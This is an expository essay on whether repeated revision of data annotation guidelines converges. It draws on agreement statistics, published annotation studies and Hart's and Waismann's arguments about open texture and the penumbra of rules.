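# Whether iterative refinement of annotation guidelines converges

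## Annotation guidelines and the cycle that revises them

Annotation guidelines are written instructions for people who label data. These annotators read a text, look at an image or listen to a recording, then pick a label from a fixed list. Developers use some of the labeled examples to train machine-learning systems and others to test them. Social scientists, who sort interviews and newspaper articles in a similar way, call the instructions a codebook.

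Few teams get annotation guidelines right on the first attempt. They usually write a draft and then revise it in rounds. In each round, several people independently label the same material using the current draft, and the team rewrites the guidance for cases where their labels differ.

Labels in established datasets are often wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimates that about 6 percent of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and up to 30 percent in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels. Bad instructions are only one possible cause, along with tired or careless annotators, but a project can fix them by rewriting them.

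### What a guideline contains

A website might want to find personal attacks among its readers' comments. Annotators read one comment at a time and label it "personal attack" or "not". These two labels are the label set, and they don't define what counts as an attack. One annotator will count "this is a stupid argument" as an attack on the person who made the argument, and another will not. The guideline is the text that explains how to choose between the labels, and it is meant to help annotators make the same choice.

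*Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) offers a template with four parts: a short description of the task, a description of each label, some labeled examples, and instructions for ambiguous cases. For the website, the label description might be "a personal attack insults, demeans or threatens another participant". "You are a liar" would be an example of a personal attack, and "that figure is a lie" would be an example of a comment that isn't one. An exception might cover readers who quote an insult to complain about it, and a tie-breaking rule might assign "personal attack" to any comment that both criticizes an argument and insults its author.

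Tie-breaking rules in annotation guidelines often pick one of two defensible answers. Stollenwerk's handbook gives an example from product reviews: "My brother thought this dishwasher is the best ever. I don't agree." "Negative" is a reasonable label because the reviewer dislikes the machine, but "neutral" is also reasonable because the review contains praise. The handbook's template labels every mixed review "neutral". This makes the labels consistent, but choosing "negative" would have made them just as consistent.

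A team can change the label set and the guideline separately. The website could keep its two labels and rewrite every sentence that explains them, or it could add a third label, "I don't know". *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) recommends this label so that annotators need not force an unclear text into a category that doesn't fit. Changing the label set alters the question that annotators answer, so figures from before and after the change are hard to compare.

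### The MATTER cycle

James Pustejovsky and Amber Stubbs gave the standard account of the whole process in *Natural Language Annotation for Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly handbook. They call the process MATTER, for Model, Annotate, Train, Test, Evaluate, Revise.

In the Model step, the project leaders decide what they want to capture and collect the material. Pustejovsky, Bunt and Zaenen, in *Designing Annotation Schemes*, define a model as a triple, M = ⟨T, R, I⟩, where T is a vocabulary of terms, R is the relations between the terms, and I is their interpretation. For the website, the terms would include "attack" and "target", one relation would link an attack to its target, and the interpretation would specify, for example, whether a politician who never visits the site can be a target. The leaders then pass on the unlabeled comments and a specification of the labels.

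In the Annotate step, the team turns the specification into a guideline, recruits and trains annotators, and gives the same comments to at least two of them. Where the annotators disagree, someone decides the final label, a process called adjudication. *Annotation and Adjudication*, the handbook's chapter on this step, calls the result the gold standard, the labeled collection from which the machine will learn.

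To adjudicate, a team can have an experienced annotator rule on each disputed comment, take the label with the most votes, or use a statistical model that weights each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. They found majority voting in 68 and manual adjudication in 29, while 92 did not make the method clear. The choice affects the guideline because a majority vote produces only a label, whereas an expert who rules that a disputed comment is an attack normally has a reason. The team can write that reason down as a rule for similar comments.

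In the Train and Test steps, developers fit an algorithm to most of the gold standard and run it on the portion they held back. In *Overview of Annotation Creation*, Finlayson and Erjavec (2016) replace these two steps with one, Leverage, because some projects label text to examine a linguistic theory and never train an algorithm. Either way, the team then has results to examine.

In the Evaluate step, developers work out where the results fall short and why. For example, the website's system might miss sarcastic insults, and developers might find that annotators labeled sarcasm inconsistently in the training data. *Testing and Evaluation*, the handbook's chapter on these steps, advises developers to list the parts of the annotation scheme that they could change later to improve performance. They then use this list in the Revise step.

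Finlayson and Erjavec describe Revise, the last step of the cycle, as more an arrow back to an earlier stage than a stage itself. According to *Revising and Reporting*, the chapter on this step, the team may reconsider the collection of texts, the model and its specification, the annotation task and the annotators, or the algorithm, though most teams will have been revising all along.

### The inner loop

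Much of that earlier revising happens in a smaller loop called Model-Annotate-Model-Annotate (MAMA), which teams run before they label the full collection. The leaders propose a model, annotators apply it to a small sample, everyone looks at the result, and the leaders revise the model. Pustejovsky and colleagues also call this the "babbling" phase and usually illustrate it with TimeML, a standard for marking times and events in text.

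Finlayson and Erjavec compare this to developing a scientific hypothesis. The sample can refute the model, for instance when it contains a major category that nobody had thought of or when agreement is too low. They also describe a still smaller loop for cases where the model is sound but the guideline is badly worded. The team then rewrites the guideline and leaves the labels alone.

In one round on the website, two annotators might independently label 50 comments and disagree about "only an idiot would believe this", posted in reply to a reader who plainly does believe it. One labeled it a personal attack because the target is obvious, while the other did not because the comment names nobody. They discuss it with the project leader, who adds a sentence to the guideline saying that an insult to a class of people is a personal attack when the person addressed clearly belongs to that class.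 In the next batch, somebody tells a lawyer "I'd expect nothing better from a lawyer", and the annotators have to decide whether expressing low expectations is an insult.

When agreement is low, the leaders can rewrite the guideline or retrain the annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the same choice for annotators who join mid-project and train on a few documents that already have gold-standard labels. If their labels do not match the gold standard well enough, the leaders retrain them or, preferably, refine the guideline, which makes the labels easier for others to reproduce.

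Project leaders decide when the inner loop ends, normally by looking at agreement. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, draws the procedure as a flow chart whose only question is whether the process is reliable. The team writes guidelines and tests reliability, repeating both steps until the answer is yes, and then begins full-scale annotation. The leaders then hand on a tested model, a guideline and, usually, a group of annotators who have debated comments over several meetings.

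People who have discussed hard comments together may agree because of what they remember from the discussion, which a newcomer with only the document would not have. Klie and colleagues pass on a similar warning from the content analysis theorist Klaus Krippendorff that experts who run a pilot may rely on implicit knowledge that does not transfer to other annotators. One annotation course addresses this problem in its assignment page, *Semester Project*. Student groups revise their guidelines until agreement is satisfactory, then give them to a different group, which has to label the data from the specification it receives.

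Project leaders also have a practical reason to stop revising the guideline early. Stollenwerk's handbook points out that changing it after production has begun means going back over everything annotators have already labeled. Few teams publish how their revisions went. Only 31 of the papers that Klie and colleagues examined, about one in ten of those with manual annotation, mentioned refining the scheme or the guideline. Teams surely revise more often than they report, but unreported rounds can't be used as evidence on whether refinement converges.

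### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two annotators, A and B, have each labeled the same 100 comments.

| | B: attack | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Observed agreement, A_o, is the share of comments on which they chose the same label: (20 + 60) / 100 = 0.80.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither annotator had read the comments. Chance agreement, A_e, is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Both used "attack" for 30 percent of comments, so they would agree on "attack" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and on "not" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A_e is the sum, 0.58.

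Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

So 80 percent agreement is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when one label is rare. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a label that covers 95 percent of the items. Chance agreement is then 90.5 percent, so two annotators who agree on 90 percent of items have done worse than chance.

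Krippendorff's alpha generalizes the idea by comparing observed with expected disagreement (α = 1 − D_o / D_e), so it can handle missing labels, disagreements of different severity and any number of annotators.

### When projects stop

The conventional target is a coefficient of about 0.8. Artstein traces its use in computational linguistics to a recommendation by Jean Carletta, who took it from Krippendorff. By Krippendorff's standards, a value between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. He later called 0.8 the absolute lower limit and 0.9 the better choice. The scale of Landis and Koch is more lenient, with the website's 0.52 counting as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 as "substantial". Klie and colleagues call these bands arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, which seems right. The numbers are useful as conventions for how much disagreement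 researchers in a field will accept.

Boudoua and colleagues also recommend a minimum agreement of 0.8, reached by at least two experts on a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles. They say from experience that "two rounds of annotation are usually sufficient", but they base the decision to stop on the agreement figure and allow for more rounds. Their guide draws on the practice of one French research unit and gives no count of the projects that support this estimate.

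*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) sets a stricter rule. Annotators who miss the threshold discuss their disagreements, then label the same items again in shuffled order until they pass. Because they have already discussed those items, they then move to a new sample, and the process ends only when they reach the threshold on a new sample on the first try.

Even the strict rule only determines when to stop, and there may still be problems left to find. Suppose the website's two annotators improve until, out of 100 comments, they both choose "attack" on 26 and both choose "not" on 66. On the other eight they disagree, with each annotator alone choosing "attack" on four. Kappa is now 0.81, which is high enough by most handbooks' standards for them to begin. At that rate, they would disagree on about 8,000 comments on a site with 100,000. Some of these disagreements will be slips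 of attention and others will involve comments that the guideline does not settle, but kappa does not distinguish between the two. The number of disagreements at a given kappa also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks made up only 5 percent of comments, a kappa of 0.8 would mean the annotators disagreed on fewer than two in a hundred.

An overall agreement figure can also hide a part of the data where the guideline barely works. Artstein reports a project in which four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall, just short of the conventional threshold. It was 0.794 for replies that answered the question, but only 0.097, close to chance, for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. Artstein and Poesio also note that agreement does not prove correctness, since two annotators can share a prejudice.

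With a sample of 50 comments, a measured kappa near 0.8 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 on either side, by the usual large-sample approximation. A team that tests after every round and stops the first time it passes will therefore sometimes stop because of a lucky batch. The choice of comments also matters. Klie and colleagues advise including as many corner cases as possible in the pilot, which helps a team find problems early. Artstein requires a sample that represents the whole of the material, which a team needs to estimate how common the problems are. A pilot filled with corner cases cannot provide that estimate.

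A website that stops revising its guideline after two rounds, with agreement at 0.8, knows that its annotators agree well enough to proceed, but not what a tenth or fiftieth round would have revealed. If people kept revising the guideline wherever careful readers disagreed, would the comments it leaves in doubt become rarer until few remained, or would new ones keep appearing at a steady rate?

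## Four things that "converge" can mean

Whether a guideline converges depends on what the team counts. The website's team could count edits to the text, disagreements between annotators, old labels that a new version overturns, or comments whose labels the current version leaves in doubt. These numbers can change separately. For example, the team could stop editing the guideline while the labels of many comments remain in doubt.

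Over many rounds, each number can fall to zero, fall to a floor above zero, stay level from the start, or move back and forth. Mathematically, the number converges unless it moves back and forth forever, because even a constant sequence has a limit. So the number can converge even though the team hasn't finished refining the guidelines, for example if it finds 24 doubtful comments in every batch for ten years.

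### What a team could count

**The text** of the guidelines can converge, which a team can measure by counting the rules it added, deleted or rewrote in each round. Length is a poor substitute, since deleting two rules and adding two others can leave it unchanged. The team would need a record like the one in *Guidelines for Annotation of Narrative Structure*, the revised version of a guideline for marking up stories. That record is a numbered list of changes since the first version, starting with the removal of two categories.

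Another measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of rules that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either. If the website's guideline has 20 rules and the team drops two and adds four, the overlap is 18/24, or 0.75. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) uses a criterion based on Jaccard overlap to decide when an automated system has finished revising a codebook.

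If edits fall to zero, the document is finished. If they fall to a floor above zero, each round still adds a few rules, and if they stay level, round fifty brings as many as round one. Edits go back and forth when a team adds a rule and then removes it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a software agent revised the instructions for a language model that classified students' messages to a tutoring chatbot. The agent added a rule that requests containing "prove" or "show that" come from students who want to understand, not just get the answer. The model then applied the rule to "prove 2+2=4 for me". Its kappa against the human labels dropped from 0.77 to 0.71, and the researchers removed the rule.

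**Agreement.** Kappa rises as agreement improves, so the measure to track is its distance from 1. If that distance falls to zero, the annotators agree perfectly. If it falls to a floor above zero, kappa has levelled off below 1. If it stays level from the start, the revisions have made no difference to agreement. Kappa can also go up and down, either because a new rule reduces agreement, as in Chen and colleagues' project, or by chance. With 200 comments and a kappa near 0.7, the margin of error is about 0.1 on either side, so a move from 0.70 to 0.71 is too small to distinguish from chance.

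**The labels.** To measure how much a revision changes old labels, the team can relabel a random sample of old comments under the new version. Some labels will change just because people are inconsistent, so the team should also relabel a second sample under the old version. If 5 percent change under the new version and 3 percent under the old, the revision accounts for about 2 percentage points.

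When the share of labels that change with each revision reaches zero, the team can safely combine old and new data. If the share falls but levels off above zero, the team has to correct a few more old labels after every revision. If it stays level from the start, the labels never acquire a fixed meaning. Labels can also switch back and forth. For example, "only an idiot would believe this" might be an attack in version 3, not an attack in version 4, and an attack again in version 5.

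The number of edits to the guidelines doesn't indicate how many labels will change. Ten new rules that describe what annotators already do will change no labels, while one new sentence about readers who quote insults might change hundreds. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, dealt with this by recoding earlier messages whenever they amended a definition. They stopped revising after a full batch led to no new codes, no mergers and no changes to the boundaries between codes. They called this a stopping rule and did not claim to have found every distinction.

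**The hard-case rate.** A hard case is an item that the current guideline does not settle for competent, attentive readers. The hard-case rate is the share of hard cases in a random sample of items that the team did not use when writing the current version.

To measure it, the team can give the sample to several careful readers who have the guideline but did not attend the meetings. Where their labels differ, each reader points to the rule behind their choice. If one says "I missed that sentence", the disagreement was a slip. If they all reread the guideline and still stand by different answers, the comment is a hard case. Readers should also flag any comment for which they found no rule and had to guess. On a task with two labels, two coin-flip guesses match half the time, so a team that looks only at disagreements will miss some hard cases.

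A rate of zero would mean that the guideline settles every comment the website receives. At a floor of 3 percent, six comments in every 200 stay in doubt however long the team works. The rate stays level from the start if new kinds of doubtful comment make up as large a share of each batch as the old kinds did. It rises and falls if, say, an election brings in unfamiliar insults, the team writes rules for them, and then a scandal brings in more.

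### Five invented rounds

The figures in this table are invented. The website's team labels 200 fresh comments in each round and then revises the guideline.

| Round | Hard cases in 200 fresh comments | Rules added | Kappa | Old labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (12%) | 9 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 2 | 14 (7%) | 6 | 0.63 | 5% |
| 3 | 8 (4%) | 5 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 4 | 6 (3%) | 5 | 0.71 | 2% |
| 5 | 6 (3%) | 5 | 0.71 | 2% |

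Agreement has levelled off by the fourth round, and the hard-case rate has stopped falling at 3 percent. But the team is still adding five rules a round, for a total of 30 so far, and its latest revision overturned 20 of the 1,000 labels already assigned.

In the first round, 24 hard cases led to nine rules, so a typical rule covered two or three cases. By the fifth round, the team needed five rules for six cases. Rules that narrow will rarely apply to the next batch, so a guideline can grow steadily without reducing the hard-case rate.

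Hard cases account for little of the plateau in kappa. If both annotators still use "attack" for 30 percent of comments, a kappa of 0.71 means that they disagree on about 24 comments out of 200. At most six of those are hard cases, and the other 18 or so are slips on comments that the guideline settles. A perfect guideline that eliminated all six hard cases would raise kappa only to about 0.78. If the team instead left the guideline alone and halved the slips through better training or shorter shifts, kappa would reach about 0.82, above the conventional threshold of 0.8, with the hard-case rate still at 3 percent.

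A real team could not be so confident about its results. If it found six hard cases in 200 comments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. Two rounds with six each could therefore mean that the rate has stopped falling or that it is still falling slowly, and the team would need thousands of comments to tell which.

Measures of a real codebook can also move in opposite directions. *LOGOS* (2025) describes an automated system that uses language models to build codebooks, and reports ten rounds of revision on three datasets. The codebooks tended to shrink and the codes became more reusable, but they fitted the material less well and covered less of it. Someone who tracked only codebook size would have thought the codebooks were getting tidier.

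### Which count answers the question

Philosophers of law use "penumbra" for the cases in which competent readers of a rule can reasonably disagree about whether it applies. Whether refinement shrinks the penumbra is a question about the hard-case rate. The other counts can give the wrong answer, as two more invented projects show.

Suppose the website's money runs out after the second round, when the team has added 15 rules. Edits fall to zero and stay there, and so does the share of old labels that change, but only because nobody is working on the guideline. The third round in the table tested exactly this version and found eight hard cases, so later batches of 200 will contain about eight each for as long as the website gets the same kinds of comment. A count of edits is therefore informative only while people are still looking for reasons to edit.

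A finished pilot can create the same impression. The Blinker project at the University of Pennsylvania asked annotators to link English and French words that translated each other in parallel Bible texts. Two groups each annotated ten pairs of verses and voted on how to handle the differences, and the coordinator compiled the results into detailed rules. According to the *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project*, annotators reported a few more difficult cases once the work was well under way, and the coordinator had to hold another vote by email.

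Now suppose that the website's funding never runs out and that each kind of doubtful comment is half as common as the one before. The first kind makes up 1 percent of comments, the second 0.5 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. Once the team has written rules for the ten most common kinds, only about two comments in 100,000 are still in doubt, but there are always more kinds that need rules. Random batches of 200 would almost never contain one of these comments, though a team that searched for odd comments could keep adding rules for ever. If convergence means that edits stop, this guideline never converges, even though its hard-case rate approaches zero. Formal models of the hard-case rate address whether real hard cases become rare this quickly.

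One weakness of the hard-case rate is that it depends on who counts as a competent reader. Experienced moderators will find fewer comments doubtful than newcomers will. To compare rounds, a team needs readers with similar backgrounds, comments from the same source, and an unchanged label set, which any comparison of agreement figures also requires.

Few projects publish anything like this. When they report any of the four counts, it is usually agreement, and many omit even that. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. Papers often left out agreement values, and only 34.1 percent of tasks came with a released guideline. A language model extracted these details, though it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as two human readers matched each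 other. The true share of tasks with a released guideline may be even lower, because the audit selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Even when a guideline is released, readers can't tell from it how many rules the team added in each round unless earlier versions or a list of changes come with it.

### A stable guideline can be the wrong one

Suppose the website's only rule is that a comment is a personal attack if it contains the word "idiot", and not otherwise. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, no comment would be in doubt, and nobody would need to revise anything. The guideline would have converged in all four senses, but it would label "I was an idiot to buy this" as an attack and "people like you should be ashamed" as not an attack.

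Two sensible teams could also settle on different rules. One might count an insult to all lawyers as a personal attack when the person addressed is a lawyer, while the other might require an insult to the individual. Both teams could reach a hard-case rate of zero and still disagree about every comment of this kind.

Similarly, two research groups wrote guidelines for marking the features that users mention in app reviews, and *The Impact of Annotation Guidelines and Annotated Data on Extracting App Features* (2018) finds several crucial differences between them. Sänger and colleagues define a feature as anything that is part of the app or connected with it, and ask annotators to mark mentions of the app itself. Guzman and Maalej allow a feature to consist of non-adjacent words, which limits the kinds of model that developers can train on the data.

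Independent revisers sometimes arrive at similar rules. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the same task to three software agents, which started from scratch and ended up with similar rules for separating the categories. But all three were trying to reproduce the same human labels on the same 80 tutoring sessions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if each agent had to decide for itself what counts as, say, a student asking for help.

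*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 exercise on news coverage of the war in Gaza, in which 17 teams received the same Facebook posts and the same labels but each wrote its own guideline. Among the 16 teams that labeled the posts for bias, agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.45 between members of the same team and 0.22 between members of different teams. For propaganda, which six teams labeled, the averages were 0.40 and 0.19. One team had a kappa of 0.61 on bias among its own members but 0.12 with the other teams. The teams split over a post reporting that Hamas had invited Elon Musk to see the devastation in Gaza, with 63 percent labeling it biased against Israel and 31 percent labeling it unbiased.

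The guidelines probably explain only part of that gap. Zaghouani and colleagues used different sets of posts to measure agreement within teams and agreement between teams. Members of a team may also have held similar opinions about the war or discussed the task, and either would raise their agreement regardless of their guideline.

The most thorough comparison of guidelines for a single phenomenon comes from literary studies. In *A Shared Task for a Shared Goal*, Reiter, Gius and colleagues proposed a competition to write guidelines for marking narrative levels, which are roughly layers of storytelling. In Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, for example, a passenger on a boat recounts a story he heard from Marlow. They noted that many literary theories are underspecified, so guideline writers have to interpret the theory and extend its definitions to cover real texts.

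*A Shared Task for the Digital Humanities* (Gius, Reiter and Willand, 2019) describes eight teams' attempts to write annotation guidelines. The teams received 17 texts to practice on and produced guidelines of one to 50 pages. One guideline covered television scripts and court transcripts, which confused scholars who expected every narrative to have a narrator. Another used the test phrase "Let me tell you a story" to identify changes of narrative level. For each guideline, its authors, a second team and a group of paid students then annotated the same eight unseen texts.

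The organizers had no correct guideline to compare the entries with, and wrote that no such "ground truth" was conceivable. They scored each entry on how well it covered the theory, how easily people could apply it and how useful the resulting annotations would be. Agreement made up half of the ease-of-use score. They warned that ease of use alone could reward a guideline that marked everything, or nothing, as a narrative level. The guideline with the test phrase had the highest agreement, but a more complex one ranked second for agreement and first for usefulness, and won overall.

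Agreement between users of a guideline didn't always mean agreement with its authors. For one entry, the students' and the second team's annotations were closer to each other than to those of the team that wrote the guideline. Gius and colleagues suggest that the authors had a linguistic approach in mind, while everyone else read the guideline as literary theory.

The competition measured agreement among people who used the same guideline, and the annotators had little training. It also tested first submissions, which the teams then improved as a result of several days of discussion, so it didn't measure whether the eight guidelines would have grown more alike over further rounds. The organizers expected even the winning guideline to change. They planned to use it on a larger collection of texts and update it as new phenomena turned up.

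## The argument that no rule can settle every case in advance

The organizers expected even the winning guideline to change, which fits a well-known argument in philosophy that no set of rules can settle every case in advance. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher of language, made part of this argument in 1945, and the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed it in 1958 and 1961.

### Open texture

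In *Verifiability*, Waismann attacked a crude version of the theory that a statement's meaning lies in how people would verify it. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, then goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which, because nobody has ever needed to choose.

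Waismann called this feature of words open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor any other fact determines whether the term applies.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people know which heights are in doubt, so they can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. Waismann thought that open texture can't be fixed this way. His example was gold, which chemists of his day could identify by its spectrum. Someone might still discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. He replied "Quite so; but they might happen" to the objection that such things don't happen.

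On the website, "long comment" is vague, and the team can fix it by writing "more than 200 words". But suppose a reader registers as "Bob_is_a_liar" and posts polite remarks about gardening. Annotators have to decide whether the name is part of the comment. A sharper definition of "insult" would not have helped, because nobody on the team had thought about names.

People can easily deal with a case like this once it turns up. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways: decide the case, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms. People coined new terms for kinds of "mother" when technology let one woman supply the egg and another carry the pregnancy. The website's team could rule that names count, or add a label for abusive names. Some open texture can remain after any of these changes.

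Not everyone accepts that open texture is so widespread. Many philosophers think a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares gold's underlying nature, so science will eventually settle the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people classify things for different purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. People invented the category "personal attack" to moderate discussions, so no future discovery will reveal its true boundary.

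A more recent paper, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Annotators need the same distinction. They may hesitate over "I'd expect nothing better from a lawyer" because they can't tell whether the person addressed is a lawyer, which they might learn from the rest of the thread. They lack a rule for "Bob_is_a_liar" even though they know all the facts.

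### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra.

Cases in the penumbra share some features with the standard case and lack others. Roller skates have wheels and carry a person, but they have no engine and make little noise. A judge can't determine by logic whether these similarities are enough to make them vehicles. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded", as Hart put it, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding how to label them.

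In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart returned to his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. There he used the phrase "open texture" and argued that rules would leave some cases unsettled even without the imperfections of language, because rule-makers don't know every combination of circumstances the future will bring and so haven't fully decided what they want.

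His example is a child's electric toy car. The people who banned vehicles were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and decided that peace and quiet justified keeping those out. They never weighed peace and quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy, so a judge who asks what they intended for toy cars may find that they had no intention about them. Whoever decides the case makes the rule's aim more definite and settles part of what "vehicle" means in it.

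### The argument in five premises

Applied to annotation guidelines, the argument runs as follows.

1. Guideline writers state their rules in general terms, such as "insult" and "participant".
2. A general term has a core of cases to which it plainly applies and a penumbra of cases to which it may or may not apply.
3. The writers can't foresee every combination of features that a comment might have.
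4. Where they have not foreseen a case, they may not have decided what they want, so asking them what they meant will not always produce an answer.
5. A clarification is one more rule in general terms, so the earlier premises apply to it as well.

It follows that however many clarifications the team writes, some possible comment would still leave careful readers in doubt.

The fifth premise turns an ordinary difficulty into a regress. Lawyers have canons of interpretation, which are rules for reading other rules. According to *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, these canons "cannot eliminate, though they can diminish" uncertainty, because they too contain general terms that need interpreting.

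The website's guideline began with the sentence "a personal attack insults, demeans or threatens another participant". The table follows it through three clarifications.

| Clarification | Comment it settles | Comment still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An insult to a class of people is a personal attack when the person addressed clearly belongs to that class. | "Only an idiot would believe this" | "I'd expect nothing better from a lawyer" |
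| A remark insults or demeans people if it attributes a bad quality to them, even by implication. | "I'd expect nothing better from a lawyer" | "You're obviously new here" |
| A bad quality is a fault of character or intelligence, not a lack of experience or information. | "You're obviously new here" | "You've been brainwashed" |

Someone who has been brainwashed might have a weak mind or just bad information. A fourth clarification could cover people who have been deceived, but annotators would then have to decide which remarks accuse someone of being deceived.

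The comment "You've been brainwashed" was already doubtful under the original sentence, and the three clarifications resolved other comments but not this one. If every clarification works like that, each version leaves fewer comments in doubt than the last, even though the team never finishes.

But the third clarification also moved a comment from the core into the penumbra. Under the original sentence, "you're ugly" was plainly a personal attack. Ugliness is not a fault of character or intelligence, so annotators who follow the new wording will label the comment "not", while those who remember why the team wrote the rule will still label it "attack". The fifth premise guarantees that some doubt survives each clarification, but the total amount of doubt could still rise or fall.

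### Where the premises need qualifying

Hart thought that examples raise doubts of their own, so the labeled examples in guidelines may not offer a way around the first premise. He imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy may wonder whether he must use the same hand, or put the hat under the seat as his father did. Similarly, an annotator who sees "you are a liar" labeled as an attack has to work out which feature led to the label. It could be the accusation of dishonesty or the direct address to the reader.

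The second premise has exceptions. A team that counts only comments containing the word "idiot" as attacks has no penumbra. Hart considered a similar case, in which a judge notices that a standard vehicle travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and treats these features as necessary and sufficient. That keeps the electric toy car out of the park and lets the bicycle in, whether or not anyone wants that result. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes the practice as settling questions in advance but "in the dark".

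The conclusion should therefore be that a team can write a rule that settles every comment, but not one that also always gives the answer the team would want on seeing the comment. A guideline that keeps matching what the team wants will use words like "insult", and those words have borderline cases.

A mechanical rule sometimes does little harm. Hart observes that it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all know which side it is. The handbook rule that labels every mixed product review "neutral" is similar. Guideline writers can use such rules wherever they care more about consistency than about which label is chosen.

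Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. A team with a closed archive of 10,000 comments doesn't have to foresee any cases, because it can read every comment and rule on each one. But the team is then labeling the data itself and has little use for a guideline. Hart's argument concerns rules that people will apply later without further direction, which a website needs if it receives new comments every day.

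Hart concedes that complete rules would be possible in a world with a finite number of features whose combinations people knew in advance. The number of possible online comments is finite in a sense. If a website allows comments of up to 1,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, there are roughly 10^2000 of them. Nobody could review that many, and a list of them would leave out the thread and the news events that give a comment much of its meaning.

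### What follows about the size of the penumbra

If the premises hold, the penumbra always contains some possible comments, but the hard-case rate covers only the comments that readers actually post. A possible hard case may never arise in practice. Jewelers, for example, have long managed without a rule for gold that emits unknown radiation. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann wrote that there will always remain a possibility, "however faint", that people have overlooked something relevant to how they use a term.

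So a guideline can have endless gaps and almost no hard cases, as in the invented example where each new kind of doubtful comment was half as frequent as the one before. None of the five premises is about how often anything happens, so they can't show that the hard-case rate will be large or that it will be small.

Hart himself thought that the core of most legal rules was large. He argued that there can't be borderline cases unless some cases are clear, and that people couldn't communicate if general words had no standard instances. He warned American lawyers against a preoccupation with the penumbra. Law schools were right to study its problems daily, but a student who reads only disputed cases can conclude that every case is disputable. Project leaders who meet only to discuss comments on which annotators disagreed could form the same impression of their guideline.

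*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* responds to lawyers who went further and claimed that legal rules are only predictions of what judges will do. Hart called such a skeptic a disappointed absolutist, who expects a rule to cover everything and, when it doesn't, concludes that there are no rules. He replied that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," and gave the example of a promise to visit a friend. If someone else falls dangerously ill that day, most people would accept this as a reason to stay away. Nobody could list every such reason beforehand, but the promise still binds on ordinary days.

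Hart also thought that the penumbra varies from subject to subject. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances make people see a killing differently, and exceptions such as self-defense are few and easy to describe. A duty to take reasonable care is harder to spell out. Drivers who stop, look and listen are normally being careful, but not if they are rushing a dying man to the hospital. On the website, a rule about threats to kill another reader should behave like the rule against killing, while a rule about demeaning remarks should behave like the duty of care. The team could therefore finish most of its work on threats early and still be arguing about demeaning remarks years later.

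Hart is a legal philosopher writing about law, and he doesn't count plain and doubtful cases. His observations show that someone can accept the whole argument and still expect most cases to be easy, but they don't measure how many cases are easy under any real guideline.

### Fuller's objection: the purpose of the rule

Lon Fuller replied to Hart's 1958 article in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), published alongside it. Hart seemed to base the core, where a rule clearly applies, on the meaning of words. Fuller argued that people find a case easy because they understand what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to keep people walking there safe, so nobody needs to ask which purpose it serves.

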